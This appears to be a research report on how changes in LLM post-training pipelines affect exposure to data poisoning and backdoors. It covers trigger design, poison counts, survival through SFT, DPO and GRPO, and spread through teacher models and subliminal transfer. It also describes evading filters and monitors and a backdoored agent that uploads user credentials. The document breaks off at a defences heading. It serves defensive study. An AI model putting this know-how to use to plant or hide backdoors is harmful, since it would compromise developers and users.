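# How changes in post-training are shifting exposure to data poisoning

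## How a model is post-trained and how its data can be poisoned

Data poisoning is tampering with a model's training data to change how the model behaves. Developers train a language model in two phases, and an attacker could tamper with the data used in either. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of web pages, books and code. Post-training is all the training that follows, which turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions or an agent that carries out tasks with software tools.

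Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the difference between a pretrained and a post-trained model. Asked to continue "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 names George W. Bush, then continues with calendar trivia and scraps of web text. Tülu 3, an openly documented post-trained model, gives the name and the dates of his presidency in two sentences and stops. Post-training datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, and they contain examples or ratings of the behaviour that users will see.

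### Backdoors, triggers and attack success rate

Suppose an attacker wants a cooking assistant to recommend cinnamon whenever a question mentions a blue teapot. The attacker slips altered items into the training data. After training, the assistant handles ordinary questions as before but recommends cinnamon for any dish when the question mentions a blue teapot. The blue teapot is the trigger, and the planted behaviour, which appears only when the trigger is in the input, is a backdoor. Poisoning doesn't require a trigger. The attacker could aim for cinnamon in every recipe, though ordinary testing would soon reveal that.

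The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the planted behaviour appears. If the assistant recommends cinnamon in its answers to 180 of 200 test questions that mention the teapot, the rate is 90%. Researchers usually also run the same questions without the trigger, because a backdoor that also appears in normal use is easier to notice.

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, measured attack success with and without the trigger on small open models. Their dataset held 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Tampering with 90 of these refusal examples (2%) gave an attack success rate above 90% with the trigger and near zero without it. The number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share of the dataset, since Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs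 Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number needed hardly grew with the dataset.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Post-training normally begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates examples. One data item is a prompt together with a good response to it. Training raises the probability that the model gives to each successive token of the response, a token being a word or a piece of one. The quantity that training makes small, the loss, is

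$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th of the response's $T$ tokens, $y_{<t}$ denotes the tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability assigned by the model with its current parameters $\theta$. The loss is low when the model assigns a high probability to the example response.

The sum runs over the response only. Lambert explains that developers mask the prompt out of the loss so that the model learns to answer questions rather than write them. An attacker would therefore want above all to change the response, because the model learns to produce that text. The prompt still matters because it is the context in which the model learns to give that response, and the trigger goes there. In the cooking example, a poisoned item is a question that mentions a blue teapot, followed by an answer that recommends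 cinnamon.

### Preference training

Many qualities of a good answer are easier to recognise than to write down, so the next stage uses comparisons. One item of preference data is a prompt with two responses, one marked better and the other worse. In the older method, developers first train a separate reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. They fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

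$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad L_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and $r$ is the reward model's score. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, it assigns that preference a probability of 88%, and the loss is about 0.13. With the same scores, swapping the two labels raises the loss to about 2.13, so training pushes the scores towards the opposite order.

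That swap is the easiest change for an attacker to make, because it only requires marking the cinnamon answer as the better one in items where the teapot appears, not writing a new response. The way developers collect comparisons can also multiply the effect. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the model that set the pattern for ChatGPT. OpenAI had contractors rank between four and nine responses at a time and trained on every pair within each ranking. A single ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, all from one person.

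Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. Poisoned comparisons affect users only if their influence survives both the reward model's training and the reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. It replaces the score $r(x,y)$ with $\beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which measures how much more likely the response has become than it was under the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with $\beta$ a constant. The same label swap works on DPO, and probably works better. On a model with 1.7 billion parameters, Sanderson and colleagues reached a 100% attack success rate by swapping 2% of the DPO pairs and poisoning nothing else, whereas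 swapping 5% of the reward model's pairs had almost no effect on its own.

### Reinforcement learning on graded tasks

In this stage the model practises on tasks, each of which is one data item. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, defines a task as a problem, an environment to work in and a verification system. The verification system, or grader, is the program or model that scores an attempt. A mathematics task may need only a question and a known answer. A coding task comes with a copy of a software project, and the grader runs the project's tests. When a rule computes the score, as in these examples, the score is called a verifiable reward.

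The item contains no response to imitate, because the model writes its own attempts. A widely used method for learning from them is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model makes a group of $G$ attempts at the same task, the grader gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each attempt receives an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{d}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's average score and $d$ is its standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Say the model tries a task eight times and passes twice, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of about 1.73 and each fail one of about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the passing attempts more likely and those of the failing attempts less likely. When all eight pass or all eight fail,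 every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Later recipes adjust the formula. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes a model whose data and training code are all public, leaves out the division by the standard deviation, because dividing gives extra weight to tasks the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails.

An attacker cannot rewrite responses or swap preference labels here, but can still tamper with the grader, the wording of the task or the contents of the environment. A poisoned grader could give full marks to any answer that mentions cinnamon when the task mentions a blue teapot. However, the formula compares only attempts that the model actually made, so if none of them mentions cinnamon, the grader has nothing to reward. The attack therefore works only if the model produces the behaviour by chance, or if the task's wording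 or poison from an earlier stage has made it likely.

Sanderson and colleagues argue that GRPO with rule-based rewards is robust to preference poisoning by construction, since it uses no outside preference labels. They exclude decentralised training, where untrusted machines generate the attempts. The argument holds only for labels, because people or models still have to supply the tasks, reference answers and tests. For much of the coding data in Olmo 3, models wrote both the solutions and the test cases, and Ettinger and colleagues kept a problem if its solution passed more than 80% of its tests. This filter checks only whether a solution and its tests agree, so it would not expose a pair that someone had made wrong in the same way.

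Some 2026 recipes add on-policy distillation. The model being trained (the student) again writes its own attempts, but a teacher model corrects them token by token, based on the probabilities it would have assigned. Lambert reports that several developers train specialist teachers, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4, and use this method to merge their skills into one student. An attacker would then want to target a teacher or its training data.

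### What does not count as poisoning

Prompt injection happens while a model is in use. An attacker hides an instruction in a web page, email or file, and the model follows it when it reads the text. This does not alter the model's parameters, and the effect normally ends once the text is no longer in the model's context. Poisoning changes the parameters, so every copy of the model is affected. A prompt injection can lead to poisoning if a developer records a session in which the injection succeeded and later trains on the record.

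Malware in a model file is an ordinary computer security problem. The file contains code that runs on the machine of whoever loads it, regardless of what the model has learned. A scanner can look for such code, but it cannot find a backdoor that way because a backdoor consists only of values in the model's weights.

Bad data is common even without an attacker. The honest contractors in the study by Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI, and one researcher told them that buggy website clones make many practice environments useless. Developers look for such faults. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek has one model inspect each new coding environment for factual errors, tests that do not match the task and ways to cheat, and another model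 repair what the first finds. Honest mistakes tend to vary, so their effects on the trained model partly cancel out, whereas poisoned items all push the model the same way and may each look like sound work.

### From the pipeline of 2022 to that of 2026

InstructGPT and Olmo 3 went through much the same stages, but their data came from different places.

| | Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Ettinger and colleagues, 2025 |
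|---|---|---|
| Example responses | Contractors wrote them, for about 13,000 prompts | Other models wrote them, about 2.3 million in all |
| Preference data | Contractors ranked responses to 33,000 prompts | A strong model's response counts as better than a weak model's, for 200,000 prompts |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 prompts from customers | About 105,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and chat |
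| Source of the score | A reward model trained on the contractors' rankings | Rules, test cases and, for chat, a model acting as judge |

In 2022 OpenAI relied on a small, known group of people to write and rank answers for its training data. It hired about 40 contractors through the platform Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI, chose them with a screening test and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Outsiders already had a small part, since customers supplied most of the prompts, with a limit of 200 per user, but they did not write or rank the answers.

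Cost drove much of the change. In *A Survey on Efficient Large Language Model Training*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe manual annotation as increasingly expensive and say that adding more data brings diminishing returns. They catalogue the methods by which models generate and judge data instead. Developers can also focus their post-training work mainly on data. DeepSeek introduced no new post-training algorithm in its September 2026 release, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* attributes essentially all of its post-training gains to better data and environments.

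Five changes bear on who could tamper with a model:

- Other models write many of the responses that a new model imitates, a job that contractors used to do.
- AI judges supply preferences and scores that once came from human raters, as the open model Qwen3 32B does for chat in Olmo 3.
- Outside companies build and sell reinforcement learning tasks and environments, and Barber and Denain found both new start-ups and established labelling firms such as Surge and Mercor in the business.
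- Developers train agents on trajectories, the step-by-step records of what an agent or a person saw and did during a task, and DeepSeek builds coding tasks out of work sessions from its employees and outside partners.
- Users of released models provide deployment data, meaning their conversations, ratings and actions, which a company such as Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, can turn into new training tasks.

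## What makes a pipeline more or less exposed

A pipeline's exposure is how easily an outsider or an insider could get an effective poison into a training run. It depends on the answers to five questions:

- Who can write to the data? Employees, contractors, vendors and users may all be able to, and so may anyone who tampers with a model that generates data.
- What checks does the data pass before training? Developers use filters, automatic tests and human review of samples.
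- How much poison does the attack need?
- Does later training remove the poison's effect?
- Would anyone notice, either in the data or in the finished model?

An attack has to overcome all five obstacles, and a change in post-training can strengthen one while weakening another. Suppose a developer stops buying answers from 40 contractors and has a single model write them. Far fewer people can now alter an answer, but anyone who tampers with that model can influence every answer it writes, so the attacker no longer has trouble producing enough poison. Whether the developer is safer depends on which obstacle had been holding attackers back.

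For pretraining, that obstacle seems to be access. Anthropic, which took part in the study by Souly and colleagues, argues that attackers' main difficulty was getting any document they control into the training data, not the number of documents, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. A contractor or data vendor in post-training already has this access because the developer pays them for the data, so their chances of success depend on the other four questions.

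### Count against share

The poison count is the number of poisoned items in a dataset, and the poison share is the fraction of the dataset they make up. Suppose an attacker gets 200 poisoned items into a set of 10,000 reinforcement learning tasks, a share of 2%. In a set of a million example responses, the same 200 items would be a share of 0.02%. If 200 items are enough regardless of the dataset's size, both sets are vulnerable, but if the attack needs a 2% share, the attacker has to place 20,000 items in the larger set. Real datasets also differ widely in size. Olmo 3's training, for example, used over 20 times as many example responses as reinforcement learning prompts.

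Earlier work on pretraining mostly assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data. Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by pretraining 72 models, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text that contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, yet at every size 250 documents were enough to teach the behavior and 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

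Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to post-training. Using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, they taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch into German when a trigger appeared. Success passed 80% with somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and fitted a formula to the results:

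$$\text{ASR} \approx 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

Here ASR is the attack success rate, $n$ is the size of the dataset and $k$ is the poison count. The term $0.86^k$ shrinks quickly as $k$ grows, and once it is close to zero, the size of the dataset hardly matters. Under this formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples for 80% success in a dataset of 1,000, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The formula describes only the range they tested, and they point out that other formulas could fit the same points.

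One weakness of the Llama experiment is that only the harmless part of the dataset grew, because the researchers added exactly one clean example of the model refusing a harmful request for every poisoned example. A developer's safety data would normally grow too, and refusals contradict this poison most directly. The German experiment partly addresses this concern because its clean examples were ordinary questions with English answers, the same kind of item as the poison. The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the number rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers lowered the rate.

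More complicated behaviour seems to require more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to do the task a user asked for and also to upload the user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. Across 161 training runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% success, even when these made up close to half the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. When they grouped the runs by the poisoned share of the data, they found no steady trend. This supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters, though they varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues.

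Other attacks do depend on share. In Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, a poison that shifts a model's general sentiment worked as well with 2,000 poisoned examples in 5,000 as with 4,000 in 10,000. Damage to a model's overall quality also follows the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained pairs of models with and without random poison and compared how well they predicted clean text. The loss of quality roughly followed a power law:

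$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, and $\varepsilon$ is the poison share. $C$ and $a$ are fitted constants that depend on model size and training time. Diluting the poison from 2% to 0.02% would cut the damage a hundredfold if $a$ were 1, and ten-thousandfold if $a$ were 2.

The trigger probably explains much of the difference. Clean examples almost never contain it, so adding more of them does little to weaken the backdoor, whereas all the clean data counteracts a poison meant to act on every input. Preference data does not fit this division neatly. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr in which a triggered backdoor failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned. That poison had to pass through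 a reward model to reach the language model.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a partial theoretical explanation for why a tiny share of poisoned data can be enough. They used a toy model, a classifier made of a single artificial neuron, to work out how strong a trigger must be at a given poison share, where strength means how far the trigger moves the input. When the neuron could not adapt its features to the data, the required strength grew as the share to the power −1/2. When it could, as modern networks do, the power was −1/4. If the share falls by a factor of 10,000, the attacker needs a trigger 100 times stronger in the rigid model but only 10 times stronger in the adaptive one, so on this account the share still matters, but only weakly. They found the same kind of gap between rigid and adaptive models in small image classifiers.

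### When clean data helps the attacker

Adding clean data can even make a poison stronger. A model can pick up a trait from statistical traces in another model's output, although the text has nothing to do with the trait. Clarke and colleagues used this to plant a backdoor in Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They told one copy to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts that contained a certain name. A second copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written without the German instruction, for prompts with other names or no name. With this mix, the trained copy gave German answers to 72% of the test prompts that contained the name and to none of the others.

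In the poisoned lists the name and the number task always occur together, so nothing in the data ties German to the name in particular. The clean lists supply the same task without the name or the trait, and that contrast turns the name into a trigger. The researchers offer a simple regression model of the effect:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

$L$ is the fraction of the trait that the model shows when the trigger is present. The numbers of poisoned and clean examples are $n_p$ and $n_c$, and $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent training's tendency to keep the model near its starting point. With illustrative values of $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an $L$ of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises $L$ to about 76%, while adding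 the same number of unrelated ones ($q=0$) leaves it at 3%.

Under the formula, $L$ also cannot rise much above 3% with only 50 poisoned examples, however much clean data there is. In the experiment, the backdoor appeared once a dataset with 100,000 clean examples contained about 500 poisoned ones. When poisoned examples were so rare that a typical training batch held less than one, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor again.

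A developer who tests a vendor's data by training a model on it alone could therefore find nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by mixing that data with clean data of the same kind. The result comes from small models and poison that the researchers built themselves, but the effect isn't limited to lists of numbers, since it also appeared with old-fashioned bird names and in an image classifier.

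A large dataset does not reliably protect against triggered backdoors in SFT. An attacker needs between a few dozen poisoned examples, for simple behaviours, and about a thousand, for credential theft. Dataset size gives more protection against poison meant to affect the model's behaviour on all inputs, and possibly against poisoned preference data.

### Whether anyone would notice

Most developers look first at benchmark scores, but poisoning changes these very little. *PoisonForge* (2026) reports results for 12 open models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on data containing 1% poison. Scores on three standard benchmarks moved by 1.0 percentage point on average and by no more than 3.4 points in any case. The effect is also small in Seddik and Seddik's theoretical toy model, where the change in accuracy on clean inputs scales with the square of the poison share. A 1% share therefore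 has an effect on the order of one part in 10,000.

Ordinary fine-tuning can easily hide a change of that size. Souly and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 100 questions from the ARC-Easy science test. It answered 95% correctly before fine-tuning, 50% after fine-tuning on clean data, and 75% after fine-tuning on data with 100 poisoned examples in 1,000. The poisoned model may have scored higher than the clean one because its training data was more varied.

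Using too much poison can expose an attack. In the credential experiment, the backdoor usually stayed inactive without its trigger as long as the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones. In this range, 31 of the 36 successful runs misfired on at most 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of 27 where poison outnumbered clean data. Pallakonda and colleagues describe this as a narrow window for the attacker, between too little poison to work and too much to stay hidden. The window widens with the amount of clean data, though, from almost nothing with a thousand clean examples to very wide with a million.

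The agent's replies to users never mentioned the upload, because the researchers had added the malicious action to otherwise normal conversations without changing the replies. A monitor that inspected each action before it ran caught every upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate actions, but all the uploads in that test were identical.

### Whether later training removes the poison

Later training often weakens poison that enters early. Souly and colleagues took copies of GPT-3.5-turbo that had been poisoned to switch into German and trained them further on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%.

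Those examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour, and a developer who does not know about the backdoor would include such examples only by luck. General clean training still helps. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that the developer's clean SFT cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning did not reliably remove the rest, and in one setting the success rate in the 30-billion-parameter agent rose from 6% to 12%. This fits how reinforcement learning works, because it corrects only what the model does in its practice attempts. If the trigger never appears in those attempts, the backdoor never lowers the model's reward.

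Some poison survives clean post-training almost intact. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining corpus and then ran clean SFT, DPO and GRPO. Their most effective documents described the link between trigger and malicious command as if it were a normal fact about computer systems, instead of showing the model sample conversations. The 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of triggered requests after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after GRPO. If the attempts were independent, a rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to produce the GRPO figure.

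In that study, the backdoor's success rate after GRPO rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion, so results from small models may not carry over to larger ones. The rate also depended heavily on the trigger, and was only 10.5% on the largest model when the trigger was a rare string of symbols instead of ordinary file paths. Clean post-training may therefore remove one backdoor and leave another from the same attacker, so developers can't rely on it as a general defense.

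### Several poisoned sources at once

In the experiments described so far, the later stages were clean. Sanderson and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker reaches more than one stage. They poisoned SFT, DPO and the preference data for a reward model, separately and in combination. They used Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. After training the reward model, they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older reinforcement learning method than GRPO. The poisoning was always meant to make the model comply with a harmful request when the prompt contained a trigger phrase.

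When they poisoned SFT and kept the next stage clean, the attack success rate after DPO or PPO was close to zero in all four models. The picture changed when the next stage contained poison with the same trigger. These are the results for the smallest model after SFT and DPO:

| Refusal examples poisoned in SFT | Preference pairs swapped in DPO | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% (180 of 4,500) | None | 0% |
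| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 2% (90) | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% (about 23) | 1% | 100% |

The SFT part of the most successful attack was tiny, since 23 items are less than 0.1% of the whole SFT dataset.

Sanderson and colleagues use the term "single-attacker illusion" for the general pattern in which attacks look harmless when tested alone but are dangerous in combination. That description is too strong for DPO, where swapping 1.5% of the preference pairs alone succeeded more than nine times in ten. Their comparison of budgets is also rough, because it equates 0.5% of the refusals plus 1% of the preference pairs with 1.5% of the pairs, although the percentages refer to different datasets.

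In the version with a reward model, poisoning only the SFT data or only the preference data had almost no effect after PPO, but poisoning both produced high attack success in the three larger models. The smallest model resisted the attack even when 10% of the preference pairs were swapped. This is probably because a poisoned reward model can only reward compliance if the model being trained sometimes complies, and the poisoned SFT examples make sure that it does.

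A clean stage between two poisoned ones can stop them from reinforcing each other. When the researchers ran clean DPO between poisoned SFT and poisoned PPO, it suppressed the backdoor so well that the poisoned reward model could not restore it. Two attackers who did not coordinate also gained nothing from each other. When SFT and DPO were poisoned with different triggers, each trigger had its own separate effect, and when both appeared in a prompt, the poison from the later stage dominated.

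These results come from models of at most 8 billion parameters and one kind of planted behaviour, compliance with harmful requests. They may understate the danger for frontier models, since the smallest model resisted the PPO attack while the larger ones did not, and Hu and colleagues also found that attack success increased with model size. But frontier developers also train for much longer on graded tasks, a stage the experiments left out. The experiments also don't show how a subtler behaviour, such as a bias in code or advice, would fare.

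### What more suppliers change

A developer that buys data from more suppliers gives more people a chance to tamper with it. If each supplier independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 5% with five suppliers and 18% with twenty. More suppliers also create more opportunities for attacks that poison both SFT and preference data. With one supplier for each stage, there is only one pair an attacker could use. With five for each, there are 25, although the same attacker, or two who agree on a trigger, must compromise both suppliers in a pair.

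Splitting the work among suppliers protects the developer more if an attack needs a fixed share of the dataset than if it needs a fixed number of examples. Suppose twenty suppliers each deliver 50,000 examples, for a total of one million. If an attack needs 2% of the total, an attacker inside one supplier has to poison 20,000 examples, or 40% of its delivery, and even a casual review would have a good chance of finding something odd. If the attack needs only 200 examples, that is 0.4% of the delivery. A reviewer who reads 100 examples at random then has about a one-in-three chance of seeing a poisoned one, and would still have to recognise it as poison.

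## Training data written by other models

Other models now write many of the examples that some models learn from, and contractors no longer write most of them. Two reasoning models with public weights, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1, wrote a large part of the example responses used to train Olmo 3. In Olmo 3's preference data, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B wrote the better response in each pair, and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the worse one.

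Training text written by a model is called synthetic data. The model that writes it is the teacher, and the model trained on it is the student. Developers with strong models can use their own as teachers, as the developers of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 did with their specialist models. Others use outside models, through a paid service or by downloading the weights.

Luo and colleagues compare data-efficient training methods and give synthetic generation their lowest rating for dependence on existing data and their highest for dependence on models. Some methods also use a model for quality control. In LANCE, which their survey covers, a model generates, cleans, reviews and labels the data, so a fault in that model could affect both the data and its review.

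Developers may also train on synthetic data without knowing it. Contractors who are paid per answer have an incentive to let a chatbot write their answers. If they don't disclose this, the developer trains on output from a model it didn't choose and records the answers as written by people.

### The argument that synthetic data is safer

A developer that replaces its contractors with one model has fewer people to trust and can inspect the remaining author as often as it likes. For the change to lower exposure, though, several things have to be true:

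- The teacher is free of poison.
- The prompts sent to the teacher are free of poison.
- The answers that come back are the ones the teacher wrote.
- If poison does get in somewhere, having a model rewrite the material removes it.

The claim about rewriting matters most, because if it holds, the developer can afford to be wrong about the teacher or the prompts.

### Does ordinary poison pass through a teacher?

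Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, tested whether poison spreads from a teacher model to the data it writes. They poisoned 2% of the fine-tuning data for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They then asked the model ordinary questions and measured the infection rate, their term for the proportion of answers that contained the planted content.

Standard poisoning attacks on a teacher model barely spread to the training data it writes. One backdoor made the teacher refuse every request that contained the trigger, but the planted content appeared in only 0.02% of its answers to ordinary questions. For most standard attacks, this infection rate was below 0.5%.

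A poisoned teacher misbehaves only when a prompt contains the trigger or touches on the planted topic, and few prompts do. Liang and colleagues found that at most 0.24% of the prompts in three public datasets were relevant to the poison they were studying. They conclude that an attacker gains nothing by poisoning more of the teacher's data, even 40% of it, because someone else chooses the prompts the teacher answers.

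This is good evidence that backdoors with rare triggers don't spread. It is weaker evidence that poison tied to a topic, such as praise for a politician, doesn't spread, because a small share of a large dataset can still be a large number of examples. One of the datasets has 939,343 prompts, and 0.24% of those is about 2,250. Souly and colleagues needed fewer than 100 poisoned examples to plant simple behaviours by fine-tuning. A teacher that praised the politician whenever the name came up could therefore pass on enough examples to influence a student, even though the infection rate would look negligible.

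The result also depends on the attacker having no influence over the prompts. Liang and colleagues list public datasets, real users and crowdsourcing as the sources of developers' prompts. Outsiders can contribute to all three. Someone who knew of a backdoor in the teacher could submit a few hundred harmless-looking questions that contain the trigger, and the teacher would write the poisoned answers. A reviewer who read only the prompts would find nothing wrong.

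With a clean teacher, such questions would do no harm, and the teacher's normal answers might weaken a backdoor already in the student. A prompt can still do harm if it contains instructions that the teacher follows, and a teacher that browses the web can pick up instructions there too.

### Poison designed to spread

Liang and colleagues then designed poison to get around the lack of relevant prompts. They placed the planted content inside ordinary answers on other subjects instead of adding separate poisoned examples, so the teacher learned to produce it in reply to almost anything. The table gives the infection rates for their most contagious version, again with 2% of the teacher's data poisoned.

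| Planted content | Standard poisoning | Virus Infection Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for a politician | 0.20% | 85.64% |
| A false mathematical fact | 0.22% | 62.38% |
| A recommendation of one company | 0.06% | 87.82% |

Poisoned examples were about 30 to 40 times as common in the teacher model's output as in its training data. Liang and colleagues report that the attack then succeeded on student models trained on that output about as often as on the poisoned teachers.

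However, poison that spreads this well is hard to hide. A developer will not need a sophisticated filter to notice the same company recommended in seven answers out of eight, including answers about cooking or algebra. When the researchers had a model write linking text to blend the planted content into its surroundings, the infection rate fell to between 14% and 58%. Even at those rates, a simple count of repeated phrases might still reveal the poison.

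The poison is harder to spot in the teacher's own training data, where it makes up only 2% of the items. One filter, which looks for sudden jumps in how predictable the text is, caught 87% of the poisoned items when the poisoned content sat at random points in the answers, but only 29% when its position was chosen carefully and linking text was added. The filter also flagged about 14% of clean items. In a dataset of 10,000 items with 200 poisoned, at the 29% rate, it would find about 58 of the poisoned items and wrongly flag some 1,300 clean ones.

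### Subliminal learning

Anyone who looked for the planted content in those experiments could see it, but the number lists that Clarke and colleagues used to plant a backdoor showed no visible sign of it. Alex Cloud and colleagues had described the underlying effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their example, a teacher model with a preference for owls generates strings of random numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers develops the same preference.

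A short calculation makes this less mysterious. Suppose teacher and student start from the same parameters $\theta_0$, and training has moved the teacher by a small amount to $\theta_0 + \delta$. The student now takes one training step to bring its output on some input closer to the teacher's, with squared error as the loss. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives that describes how the output changes when the parameters change. The two outputs differ by roughly $J\delta$, and the student's step is

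$$\Delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Since a squared length cannot be negative, the step never takes the student away from the direction in which the teacher moved, and normally takes it some way along. The input could be a question about owls or a list of numbers. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind. It covers a single small step, so it does not say how much of a trait survives a full training run.

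The calculation fails if the teacher and student start from different parameters, because the student's derivatives then belong to another network and its step has no link to the teacher's change. Experimental results are consistent with this. Draganov and colleagues, summarizing that work, note that the trait almost disappeared when a Qwen model was trained on data from GPT-4o.

Using a teacher from another model family therefore looks like a simple defence. Developers don't have this defence when they merge specialist teachers into a student that comes from the same base model. Sharing a base model is convenient for training, but it also meets the condition for subliminal learning. A trait that someone plants in one specialist could reach the merged model through exercises on an unrelated subject.

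### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues found a way for a hidden preference to pass between unrelated models. Their attack, Phantom Transfer, replaces the lists of numbers with ordinary questions and answers. They took prompts from Alpaca, a public dataset of 52,000 instructions, and told the teacher to answer concisely. A hidden instruction also told it to feel warmly about a target: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. They then deleted every answer that a keyword search or an AI judge could link to the target. The remaining data looked like it was meant to teach a model to be brief, with answers such as a converted temperature or a novelist's name.

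The teachers were Gemma-3-12B and GPT-4.1, and the students were those two models, GPT-4.1 Mini and OLMo-2-13B. Each student answered 50 variations of a question about its favourite thing of some kind, and the effect was measured by how often it named the target. Students trained on clean answers almost never named it, but the rate rose clearly for nearly all combinations of teacher, student and target. One exception was GPT-4.1 as the teacher with Stalin as the target, possibly because GPT-4.1 would not express affection for him.

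The strength of the effect is hard to predict. In a later test with 20,000 examples generated by Gemma-3, the Reagan dataset had a 96% success rate on Qwen3-14B but only 6% on Gemma-4-12B, even though Gemma-4-12B has the same developer as the teacher. The Catholicism dataset had a higher success rate on Gemma (38%) than on Qwen (12%). In a test of 30 public figures as targets on three sizes of Gemma-3, more of them produced an effect in the larger models.

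It is unclear why this works. The researchers suggest that models learn similar associations in pretraining, so faint habits of wording point to the same target in each. Consistent with this, open-ended prompts, which leave the teacher more choice of words, produced much stronger poison. The success rate was above 50% with 5,000 of them, compared with less than 20% for moderately open-ended prompts. Another experiment fits this explanation less well. When the researchers pushed a teacher's internal activations towards the target, its answers praised the target openly, yet students usually learned less from them than from the subtle dataset.

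### Eleven defences and three kinds of audit

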